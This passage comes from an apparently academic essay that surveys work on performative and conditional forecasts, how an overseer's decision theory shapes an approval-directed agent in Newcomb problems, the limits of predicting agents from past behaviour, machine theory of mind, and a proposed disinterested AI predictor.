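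A conditional forecast sometimes avoids the difficulty. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers forecasts of Covid-19 infections, which may influence whether officials impose social distancing. If a forecast affects infections only through that decision, a forecaster can give a separate figure for each possible decision, and each figure has a single correct value. The counterfactual loop is also fairly safe from Heitzig's objection, because the overseer can make her judgement without seeing the system's prediction of it.

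### When the overseer has a decision theory too

Many AI systems learn by trying to maximise a score they receive after acting. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, pointed out that this can involve two decision theories. The agent uses one to choose the act it expects to score best, and the overseer uses the other to estimate how much good the act does. Oesterheld compared two versions of Newcomb's problem to find out which theory determines what the agent does.

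In the first version, the overseer sees how much money the agent received. Evidential and causal overseers give the same score, so the agent's choice depends only on its own theory. In the second version, the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. With the same predictor as before, an evidential overseer scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. A causal overseer with a credence of 0.5 that the million is there scores them at 500,000 and 501,000. Since the agent's choice causes its score, any agent will do what the overseer's theory recommends.

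| | Evidential overseer | Causal overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer sees the money, evidential agent | One box | One box |
| Overseer sees the money, causal agent | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Overseer sees only the choice, either agent | One box | Both boxes |

In the second version, a causal overseer thinks the agent should take both boxes, but she can get it to do so only by giving a score that she believes is too high. Once the agent has taken both boxes, she agrees with evidential theorists that it has probably received only $1,000, and her best estimate of its average winnings is $101,000. If she bases her scores on such estimates, the agent will take one box.

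Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to prevail should have her score each act before she learns anything new about its results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If she will judge both the act and the results, the designers should give her and the agent the same theory. Some training methods combine the two. In one that David Lindner discussed on the podcast AXRP (2025), a system's reward at each step depends partly on how well it did and partly on how much sense the step makes to humans in the long term.

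In the inspector case, the same conditions determine who must supply the missing weights. An overseer who scores the builder's submission before the inspector decides must choose how much weight to give the strict inspector. If she waits for the decision, she doesn't need a weight, but the agent choosing whether to submit still needs one.

### What past conduct shows about new conditions

A system that predicts an overseer's answers has to learn from what she has done before. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how much anyone can learn about an agent from its past behaviour, though they had AI agents in mind. They assumed that an agent has an internal model of the world, that the model is correct about the effects of the agent's acts in familiar conditions, and that the agent does what the model implies is best.

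Their main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In 40% of patients, blood pressure is at a certain level. The system will now treat patients who take a second drug that puts everyone's blood pressure at that level. Two internal models agree about everything observed so far but disagree about the new patients:

| Chance of a good result | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
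| Familiar patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and a system with the second would choose treatment 0, even though nothing in their past behavior distinguishes them.

The records limit how well or badly each treatment could do. Among the 40% of patients who already had the relevant blood pressure, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure, so they might all do well or all do badly. Treatment 1 would succeed in 40% to 100% of the new patients, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so an observer cannot rule out either choice.

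If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 90% to 100% and 45% to 55%. The observer could then be sure that the system would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. They prove exactly when each kind of prediction is possible if the change is known, as it is here. Records from several settings can narrow the ranges. But if the agent learns only that conditions have changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any of its options from its past conduct.

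The observer is like the builder who has not seen the rota. There is a fact about what the medical system would do, and she could find it out by testing the system on the new patients.

Even knowing all the chances would not settle every counterfactual. Suppose a courier can take either of two routes, and the journey time on each varies symmetrically around ten minutes. Today he took the first route and arrived two minutes late. The records fit equally well with the hypothesis that he would also have been two minutes late on the second route and the hypothesis that he would have been two minutes early. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) points out that even when an AI system accurately predicts the effects of actions, its predictions do not determine what would have happened in a particular case under a different action. This matters more to someone judging the courier's decision afterwards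 than to the courier when he sets out, because he can choose by the chances.

Researchers have also tested models that infer what other agents believe and want. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), researchers gave a model the first half of an agent's path, then altered the belief that the model attributed to the agent. For agents that were not in the training data, this lowered the model's estimate for the agent's goal by an average of 0.024 and raised its estimate for an alternative by about 0.006. The first effect held up when the researchers averaged the results for each of the 15 agents. Both effects are small, so this kind of model has so far responded only weakly to a supposed change of belief.

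*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would forecast what people and other agents will do but have no stake in the outcome. Training would never reward a forecast for the effects it has. The system would also treat "someone claimed that the plan is safe" as a different kind of evidence from "the plan is safe", so that it could predict an overseer's opinion without taking that opinion as true. The paper sets out requirements for this step but no finished algorithm. The system would start from prior credences and update them on a fixed body of evidence. If the evidence did not settle how an overseer would answer, the forecast would depend on the prior. Two such systems with the same evidence could therefore give different forecasts, just as, on Joyce's later view, two builders with the same evidence can disagree.
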